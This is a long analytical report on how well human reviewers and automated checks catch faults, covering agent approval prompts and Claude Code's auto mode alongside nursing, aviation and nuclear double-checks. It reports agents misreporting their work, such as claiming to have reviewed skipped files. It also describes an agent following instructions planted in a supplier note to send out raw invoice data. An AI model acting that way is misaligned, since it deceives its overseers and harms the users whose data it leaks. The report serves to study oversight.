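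A missed fault may be much worse than a needless refusal. In this example, the lower threshold becomes the right one again if a missed fault is 49 times as bad. But a reviewer hears about needless refusals straight away, from colleagues whose work she has delayed, and may never hear about the faults she missed.

A reliable first checker makes this problem worse because it leaves fewer faults for the second checker to find. In the circuit-board experiment, students working alone had 24 defects to find in every 80 boards, while those working after the robot went through 240 boards with nothing left to find. The second group may therefore have performed worse because unmarked defects were rare, and not because they left the work to a teammate. People who review AI systems will face the same problem as those systems improve.

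### Planting faults on purpose

If reviewers miss faults because they seldom see any, an organisation can show them more. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a fake image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. According to Cymek, this is meant to improve the detection of real threats by making threats appear less rare.

If 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, adding 50 changes with seeded faults raises the share of faulty changes from 2 to nearly 7 per cent. The reviewer in the example above would then lower her threshold and miss about 63 per cent of the faults instead of 83 per cent. But she would benefit only if she could not tell the seeded faults from the real ones. If she could, she might watch for the seeded faults and treat everything else as before.

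Seeded faults can also be used to measure a reviewer's performance. A reviewer who refuses 45 of 50 seeded changes has caught 90 per cent, and her true rate for faults of that kind is probably between 78 and 97 per cent.

It is hard to estimate how many real faults a reviewer missed from the share of seeded faults she caught. Suppose she catches 80 per cent of the seeded faults and also finds eight real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, there were about ten and she missed two. If they are twice as hard to find, she caught only 40 per cent of them, so there were about 20 and she missed 12. Nobody can tell from the seeded faults alone which estimate is right.

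Real faults may well be harder to find than seeded ones. Somebody has to think of a fault before seeding it, so no one could have seeded the San Onofre documents with in-plane vibration. A seeded fault is also likely to be a single change to an otherwise sound document, like the errors in Fox and colleagues' clinical notes, whereas a real mistake often affects several statements. To test for omissions, an organisation could remove the generator test from both the summary and the log and see whether the engineer asks for it. The organisation would also need a reliable way to stop the change if she approved it.

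### Trained staff with real responsibility

The experiments also measured performance with seeded faults, so they share these weaknesses. Faults also tend to be much more common in the experiments than at work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set of mammograms in which half the cases were cancers, compared with about three to five in 1,000 in ordinary screening. The higher rate should make laboratory readers more alert than working ones.

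Other differences could bias the results in either direction. Volunteers have less at stake than a nurse with a real patient, but they know someone is studying them. They also spend only an hour or two with a system, too little time to develop the trust that comes from months of correct answers or to learn where the system tends to fail.

Responsibility is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable for their performance, but telling them this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that had not been there, so an approver's sincere statement that she checked something is not strong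 evidence that she did.

Laboratory studies of automation bias mostly show what happens when the machine is wrong, but whether people do better with the machine overall depends on how often it is wrong. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds, which can reveal what the readers had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed cancers. Those totals do not show how often a radiologist spotted a cancer that the AI had failed to mark.

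## Experiments on approving AI agents' actions

Unlike the radiologists in the mammogram experiments, who received a machine's advice and made the decision themselves, a person supervising an AI agent can only allow or refuse the steps it takes on its own. Before a step that might do harm, the agent stops and displays an approval prompt, a short message with buttons for either choice. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, does this in manual mode before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*.

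The text of an approval prompt may be the only evidence a person looks at before authorising an agent's action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that runs a script called setup.py. The script is the source record, but the prompt shows only its name. The command looks routine, yet anyone who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

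### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

Sometimes a reviewer can't judge an action even from its exact details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a note from a supplier in which an attacker has planted instructions for AI agents. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

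The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so a careful reader of the prompt would find nothing wrong. To see the problem, she would have to remember the user's restriction and know what went into the file several steps earlier. A request to send the file to a forbidden recipient would be much easier to judge, because the recipient's name would be in the request.

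Hossain and colleagues tested how much different prompts help with safe and unsafe requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on safe requests and six on unsafe ones, for a total of 960.

The first display showed a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of what the agent had done.

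The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the decision. It quoted the user's restriction and gave the combined effect of the agent's steps, with links to the supporting log entries. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The display did not label this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare the effect with the restriction.

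| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to a statement of the effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

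Refusals of unsafe requests rose by about 31 percentage points from the first display to the last, while refusals of safe requests rose by about six. The volunteers therefore became better at telling the two apart.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the short description and the full log. Part of the reason may be that the first two displays left out the user's restriction, so the volunteers couldn't see what the user had forbidden. The third display added the restriction and the log together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

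The effect of the last step, from the log to the linked statement, is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that this step reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They give no range for the larger drop from the short description to the log, but that drop is nearly twice the margin of error on the last step, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

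The linked statement also did not help with the hardest cases, in which a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to explain such a chain.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than a normal user would see. If ten requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as the volunteers did, changing from the short description to the linked display would stop about three more unsafe requests, but people would also refuse about 58 more safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm an unsafe request could do. People would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds if unsafe ones were this rare, for the reasons the luggage experiments suggest.

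### When the statement is wrong or incomplete

The statements the volunteers read were always correct. In real use, a program would have to work out the effect of each action, and it would sometimes fail. Hossain and colleagues built such a program and tested it on 120 prepared violations. It flagged 107, marked six as having too little evidence to judge, and missed seven.

The missed violations are the dangerous errors for a reviewer, because the display would give her a confident statement that leaves out the important fact. The program missed more violations when its own records had gaps. Of 80 violations that built up over several steps, it caught 69 with complete records and 51 with partial records.

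Hossain and colleagues call for a study in which some statements are deliberately wrong or incomplete. Nobody seems to have published one with human approvers yet. The nearest test is in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), which used language models as approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when a compromised agent described its own action and 98 per cent when separate software described it.

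Their program at least records what the agent does independently of the agent's own account. Many products have only that account, which tends to be incomplete. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), agents' reports mentioned about one in 11 actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), most agents that had skipped a required file either did not disclose this or claimed to have reviewed everything. Reviewers who depend on such reports will probably do worse than the volunteers did with correct statements.

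### One dangerous command in a long session

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code by default. A second AI model would review the agent's actions, allow safe ones and block risky ones. To support the decision, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 paid testers, by far the largest experiment on approval prompts discussed here.

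The testers worked on programming tasks with the agent and approved or refused its commands. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

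Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) attributes this kind of decline to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue may not be the only cause, since someone who has just seen 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect another. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late prompts come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see that command. If it did not, the late group could contain more people who had clicked quickly from the start.

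The low human figure may be partly due to the artificial project. The testers were not working on their own code, and a person who thinks a command can only damage a practice folder has little reason to refuse it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled studies of AI oversight more broadly for mostly using artificial checking tasks. However, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

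Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent caused harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is some evidence that the trial's result also holds outside the laboratory. But users were not assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

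Giving each tester a single fault kept faults rare, as they are in ordinary work, and with so many testers the average of 13.6 per cent is accurate to within about two points. But the trial cannot show whether one tester in seven checks everything or every tester checks about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could look for the careful people and give them the important approvals. In the second, it would do better to reduce the number of prompts.

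The third objection is that Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Before the company published the trial, Cat Wu, who works there, had already said that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against biased counting. The choice of commands is a bigger concern, because Anthropic designed the check to block destructive and irreversible actions, so it should be best at catching clearly dangerous commands.

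The check has done worse on other tests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's figures from an earlier evaluation, in which the check missed 17 per cent of real actions where the agent had gone too far. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the check missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. That test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened the check since. These results are a reason to doubt that the 89 per cent figure would hold for subtler dangers, but they do not improve the human figure.

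The trial's results also do not include the number of safe commands that the testers or the check wrongly stopped. People refuse about 3 per cent of prompts in ordinary use, so the testers apparently treated the dangerous command somewhat differently from a normal one.

### Would a person add anything to the check?

Anthropic's figures give a rough estimate of how the check and the testers would perform together. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the check allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

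The check missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers stopped six of these, but would have stopped about 16 if they had been equally likely to refuse any dangerous command. They never saw the check's verdict, so it could not have influenced them, and the most likely explanation is that some commands were hard for both to recognise. This corresponds to a dependence of about 0.6 on the THERP scale, slightly above the scale's "high" level, although an estimate based on six refusals is very rough.

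More evidence also improved the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with prepared examples and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent across the original set and a new set that Anthropic had never seen. The check can also now determine whether a command would discard unsaved changes before allowing it to run, which a person who reads only the command has to find out separately.

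Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with the trial's results only if people review those changes much more carefully than the testers read their prompts.

### Plain descriptions of every action

Raw commands are hard to read, so clearer wording might help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval prompts on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of emails, travel and errands. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or sum of money involved.

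Of the 113 participants, 34 had to decide on every action. They approved 40.3 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task and 94.1 per cent of those the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

These approvals were not necessarily all errors, since some participants may have understood the action and wanted it. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is harmless and perhaps useful, but only seven let it announce in public that the user was travelling. Twelve let it read private messages, and twelve let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

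Other participants in Yan's study saw fewer prompts, either because a model had approved some actions for them or because they had set rules in advance, but this did not make them stricter. The first group approved 46.1 per cent of the prompts for actions outside the task, and the second approved 66.8 per cent. The second figure isn't fairly comparable with the others because it covers only actions that people had chosen to decide case by case. Still, neither result supports the hope that people will scrutinise each request more closely if they receive fewer. The session took only a few minutes, however, which is too short to produce much fatigue.

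### A faster display and more confident mistakes

People also review some agents' work only after it is finished. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of review with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent displays a long record of its steps, with summaries and screenshots of the pages it visited.

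In a first study, 12 people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault was that the agent could not find the child's price and made up an estimate. This happened to six people, and only three of them noticed.

A second study with 12 people tested three ways of summarising the record. A flowchart of the agent's steps did worst. People who used it recognised only 39 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong, and often explained that the steps had looked reasonable. A checklist of the task's requirements, with a list of the agent's assumptions, did best at 65 per cent. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

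Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the best features in a new display. It showed which requirements the agent had met and what the agent had assumed, and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Another 12 people judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants could also use an ordinary web browser to look up facts or repeat the task.

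Participants judged 72.9 per cent of the answers correctly with the old display and 77.1 per cent with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that the new display did not help people catch more wrong answers, since they accepted 11 of the 24 with either display. The small gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display.

When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one. Both differences are uncertain with so few people, and the time saving could be due to chance. But the combination is worrying, because people who feel sure of an answer have less reason to check it again.

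The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared it by hand from the agent's own record and deliberately kept the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. The experiment therefore partly tests what happens when a summary is wrong, which Hossain and colleagues did not examine.

Omissions bothered some participants. One said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Two others, much like the economists' sceptical buyer, became suspicious when the display listed few assumptions or none, and thought it had probably left some out.

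### Code that passes its checks

Programmers who review an agent's code are in a stronger position than any of these people, because they can read and run the code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, a fault that the checks did not detect.

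The programmers had the full requirements, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did more than run the required checks, but often the extra work could not have revealed the defect. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

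Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking broke down:

| What happened | Silent defects, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
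| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In nearly half of the cases, nobody looked at a specific risk beyond what the checks covered. Some programmers asked the agent to review its own code, which is far from an independent check. People failed to recognise the evidence much less often, but it happened five times, as it did with the battery readings at Arkansas Nuclear One.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time it takes to make the fix, so it does not prove that slower reviewers are better. Skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though each group had only six or seven people.

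The programmers fixed 28 per cent of the defects in the first three tasks and 51 per cent in the last three. Between the two rounds, they learned how their first solutions had really performed. They checked about as often afterwards, but their checks more often led them to the defect. This fits the finding that people need repeated feedback to interpret withheld information correctly, although ordinary practice could explain some of the improvement.

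A visible failure may also have made participants more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, so the result should be replicated.

These tasks were short, and two-thirds of them contained a defect. Detection ranged from 8 per cent for one task to 75 per cent for the refunds, depending on the defect, so a different set of defects could easily have produced a much higher or lower average.

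### More evidence and better organisation

The next table shows the results alongside what each reviewer could see. The faults listed for Yan's study include every action outside the task, which is a stricter standard than most users would apply.

| Experiment | What the reviewer could see | How common faults were | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, first display | A short description | Half of requests | 45% |
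| Hossain and colleagues, last display | Instructions, full history and a linked statement | Half of requests | 76% |
| Anthropic | The text of a command | One per session | 14% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | A plain description of the action | Seven of 18 actions | 60% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either display | The agent's full record and a web browser | Half of answers | 54% |
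| Dissanayake and colleagues | Requirements, code and a way to run it | Silent defects in a third of tasks | 39% |

Reviewers with more evidence did not always catch a larger share of faults. The programmers had the most evidence available but fixed a smaller share of faults than people who read a few lines about an invoice. The faults in the code were probably harder to find, and the programmers also had to repair them. Anthropic's testers did far worse than anyone else, but they were busy with other work and faults were rare. The tasks differ so much that only comparisons within an experiment can show what effect a display has.

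Hossain and colleagues provide the best comparison of this kind, and it supports giving reviewers more evidence. A reviewer who did not see the user's restriction and the file's history could only have guessed at the invoice problem. But at the study's median times, 50 approvals would take about 32 minutes with the full log, compared with about 14 minutes with the short description. Few people would keep reading full logs for every prompt in an ordinary day, so that much detail makes most sense for the few actions that could do serious harm.

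Better organisation mainly seems to save time. People decided about five seconds sooner with the linked statement than with the log, and found errors about 40 seconds sooner with the new Magentic-UI display. Neither experiment clearly showed that organisation helps people catch more errors. The 7.9-point difference estimated in the invoice study could well be real, but only a larger experiment could establish that.

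The two organised displays had different effects on confidence. In the invoice study, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the linked statement than with the log. With the Magentic-UI checklist, people became more confident in wrong answers. This may be because the invoice statements were always true and came from a separate record, while the checklist repeated the agent's false claims. If so, organising the evidence helps when someone independent does it, but can do harm when the system under review writes the summary.

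## Records of checking at work

In the experiments, researchers knew where the faults were, usually because they had planted them. In ordinary work, someone has to find the errors that checkers missed, by watching people, comparing their work with a recording or waiting for something to break. The method used can change the apparent error rate far more than the checking does.

### Medicines that two nurses check

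A trial on Australian geriatric wards, published in 1992, compared one-nurse and two-nurse checks over about 129,000 doses. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The researchers took these counts from patients' charts and staff incident reports. Other studies found 200 to 250 errors per 1,000 doses, roughly 100 times as many. Different wards and definitions may explain part of the gap, but incident reports also miss a large share of errors, presumably because staff cannot report errors they have not noticed.

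Koyama and colleagues included this trial in a 2020 review of studies on double-checking medicines. They found 13 studies and rated only three as good. Five relied at least partly on staff to report their own errors. In one trial, nurses who double-checked insulin reported their errors anonymously, while researchers searched medical records for the errors of nurses who followed the usual policy. This difference could make double-checking look safer even if it had no effect.

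The review found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the non-profit Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepted that good studies were scarce but still defended independent double checks for hospitals that use them judiciously. The two positions are compatible because only three of the review's 13 studies reported whether the checks were independent or primed.

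In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital and record how each of 5,140 doses was checked. A reviewer who didn't know how the doses had been checked then compared what the observers had seen with the patients' medical records, so errors counted even if nobody admitted them. However, a dose that matched a wrong prescription would probably have passed as correct.

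Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check for 36 of these (1 per cent) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5 per cent). For the other 231, the second check was incomplete or missing. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check than without one, but the plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher.

This is good evidence that independent checks were rare, but weaker evidence that primed checks are useless. Only 231 doses were available for comparison, and nurses may have skipped the check for reasons that also affected the risk of error. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independence helped.

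Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for these doses than for those that one nurse checked, and the errors that did occur were potentially less severe. The nurses may have asked for help when something looked wrong, which would give the second nurse a specific question to answer. More careful nurses may also have asked for more checks. The study can't separate these explanations.

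Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, and needed a second nurse to be free. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles, along with interruptions, crowded wards, heavy workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

A human factors specialist who used to observe hospital wards writes on the Human Reliability website that nurses on one ward joked about the "goldfish check", in which a colleague glanced at a bag of clear fluid from across the room and could confirm only that there was no goldfish in it. Elsewhere, a deputy ward sister followed every procedure while he watched her in the morning, but when he came back from lunch he saw her wave away a nurse who had asked for a second check. If other nurses also take more care when someone is watching, studies like Westbrook's will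 make ordinary checking look better than it is.

Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the problem of self-reporting. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, compared 89 units for newborn babies by their rules for preparing medicines. Units that double-checked only high-risk medicines had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked everything. Units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. It seems unlikely that checking some medicines is more dangerous than checking none, so the units with partial checks may treat sicker babies, or may be better at noticing and reporting errors.

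### Dictated notes and the people who heard the recording

The most encouraging figures come from clinical notes that doctors dictated to speech recognition software. Human review reduced the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, which O'Kane and colleagues cite as evidence that such review makes a meaningful difference.

The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American healthcare organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it.

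To count the errors, a student supervised by two doctors made an accurate transcript of each recording by playing it repeatedly and at different speeds. Two people compared this transcript with the three versions of the note, and two doctors judged which differences could affect the patient's care. Missed errors were found because the recordings still existed. The count was not perfect, since in a sample of notes each of the two people comparing the texts missed about a fifth of the errors the other found.

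| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | Missing words, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 63.6% | 468 | 35% |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 | 38% |
| After the doctor signed | 7.8% | 21 | 41% |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91 per cent before the doctors saw the notes, and the doctors then halved the number that remained. The transcriptionists could compare the draft phrase by phrase with the recording, which was the source record, while the doctors had their memory of the patient and of what they had said. The doctors took almost a day or longer to sign half of the notes, and nearly five months to sign one.

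Missing words made up a slightly larger share of the errors at each stage, which fits the idea that omissions are harder to catch, though the difference is small. More worryingly, doctors also signed notes with obvious gaps. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4 per cent) still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The doctors had apparently signed all sixteen without reading them closely, if at all.

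The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the one O'Kane and colleagues make. It shows that trained people can correct a text very well when they have the original recording, but not how well a doctor can correct a language model's summary of a conversation, because the 2016 software was meant to transcribe every word rather than leave anything out. The study also measured accuracy against the recording, so a symptom that the doctor forgot to dictate would not have counted as an error.

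### Sixty airline flights

Airline pilots check each other continuously. One flies while the other monitors the aircraft and the first pilot's actions, and both use checklists to confirm that they have set the controls correctly. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations from 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew and noted every departure from written procedure, however small, and whether either pilot caught it.

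He recorded 899 deviations, or about 15 per flight. The crews caught and corrected, or at least discussed, 18 per cent of them. They caught 35 per cent of the deviations in flying and operating the aircraft, but only 14 per cent of those in using checklists and 6 per cent of those in monitoring. The overall figure conceals some very large differences:

| Type of deviation | Observed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
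| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Aircraft system not set up properly | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Required call late or missing | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| Checklist used to set switches instead of verifying them | 48 | 1 (2%) |
| Verification left out | 113 | 1 (1%) |

Dismukes and Berman suggest that crews were more likely to catch deviations with obvious effects. If a pilot misunderstands an instruction from air traffic control, the controller knows what the instruction was and will probably correct the pilot. If a pilot fails to verify a setting that happens to be correct, nothing goes wrong, so nobody has a reason to mention it.

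In the checklist deviations in the table, crews were supposed to set a group of switches from memory and then confirm them against the checklist. On 48 occasions, they instead set each switch as they read out its item. A record of completed checklists would not reveal that nobody had checked the switches a second time, because every item was complete.

Captains who were monitoring also caught more of the flying pilot's deviations than first officers did, at 27.9 per cent compared with 12.1 per cent. A first officer may notice a deviation but decide it is too minor to raise with a senior colleague, so a low correction rate does not always mean that few deviations were detected.

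Most of the deviations were trivial, which makes the figure of 18 per cent less alarming. In the 31 flights that Dismukes and Berman examined for consequences, 89 per cent of deviations had no visible effect. Another 9 per cent put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as the wrong speed or an unstable approach to the runway. Earlier studies reported that crews caught more of their errors, 36 per cent on ordinary flights and 63 per cent in a simulator, perhaps partly because the observers in those studies ignored more of the minor ones. Dismukes and Berman also estimate that crews deviated on well under 1 per cent of the occasions when they could have.

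There was only one observer, so nobody could test how reliably he recorded what happened. He judged whether pilots had looked at an instrument by the direction of their heads, and would not have noticed if a pilot faced the instrument without reading it.

### Errors that passed inspection at a Finnish nuclear plant

Maintenance errors can go unnoticed for months. Laakso, Pyy and Reiman (1998), in *Human errors related to maintenance and modifications*, searched about 4,400 failure and repair reports from 1992 to 1994 for the two Olkiluoto reactors in Finland. They counted an error only if somebody found it after the maintenance staff had returned the work permit to the control room, which marks the end of the job. The study therefore shows how errors that got through the first checks were found, but not what share of all errors the plant's checks caught.

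The plant's foremen had already given each report a code for its cause. Laakso and colleagues reread the reports, discussed the doubtful ones with the foremen, and concluded that 326 involved human error. Only 100 of these had the code for mistakes by operating or maintenance staff. The foremen had filed the others under installation faults, ordinary operation or miscellaneous causes, so a count based on that code would have missed more than two-thirds of the 326.

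The reports contained 206 isolated errors, 127 of them made during refuelling shutdowns, when most maintenance takes place. Staff found about half of the 127 before the shutdown ended and another 10 per cent as the reactor started up. The remaining 39 per cent were discovered only after the reactor had returned to power.

Planned tests and preventive maintenance revealed only about a fifth of the 206 errors. Staff discovered most of the rest without setting out to check the work concerned, through alarms and control room displays, on routine walks round the plant, or while working on something nearby. Many of these errors were too minor for a safety test to cover.

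Another 14 cases were more serious because the same mistake, or the same flawed way of working, affected several components meant to back each other up. In one, workers had cut the power cables to the pumps that supplied the diesel fuel tanks. In another, they had cross-connected pressure gauges at both reactors. Half of the 14 cases arose from plant modifications, which approval gates are supposed to control.

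Eleven of the 14 cases originated during shutdowns, and about 60 per cent of these went undetected until start-up or later. One was discovered through an emergency shutdown, and another when alarms repeatedly interrupted a start-up. Planned periodic tests found about as many of the 14 as alarms did. Laakso and colleagues saw the most room for improvement in checks on installation work and in tests after modifications. Fourteen cases are too few for reliable percentages, but they suggest that dependence affects equipment as well as checkers. A plant gains little from having four copies of a safety system if the same misunderstanding disables all of them.

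### Outside approval of software changes

Many companies require a manager or a change advisory board, a committee from outside the development team, to approve software before it goes into use. DORA, a research group now part of Google, has surveyed software workers about this for years. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that teams which needed outside approval released software more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure, while their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that a more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

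Survey respondents estimated what share of their team's changes had caused a problem that needed a repair, choosing from broad ranges such as 0 to 15 per cent. Their answers could not include defects that nobody had noticed.

The lack of a correlation also does not show that boards prevent no failures. Suppose 30 per cent of a bank's changes fail, so the bank sets up a board and the figure drops to 20 per cent. Another company has no board and has always had a failure rate of 20 per cent. A survey of both would find no difference, although the board had prevented a third of the bank's failures. Companies with fragile systems or a recent disaster are probably more likely to set up a board, so this could happen in real surveys.

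Still, the result fits the theory. A board member typically reads a description of the change and has little time to examine the code. DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes during development, supported by automated tests. A colleague reads the code itself and knows the system, but may share the author's assumptions.

### What Claude Code's users approve

In Anthropic's much larger records of individual approvals, users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for whole tasks.

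The company takes the first figure as a sign that many people click without reading. The contrast with plans gives this some support, because it shows that the same kind of user is willing to refuse. But the two decisions are very different. A plan describes the user's own project in ordinary language, and she may reject it because she prefers another approach, whereas most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval. Nobody has checked which approvals were mistakes, so if one prompt in 100 should be refused, the 3 per cent that users refuse could include all of those prompts or none of them.

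The settings people choose are a clearer sign of impatience. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

Among the sessions its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found severe unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The sessions were from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. The gap persisted at every severity level the company tested.

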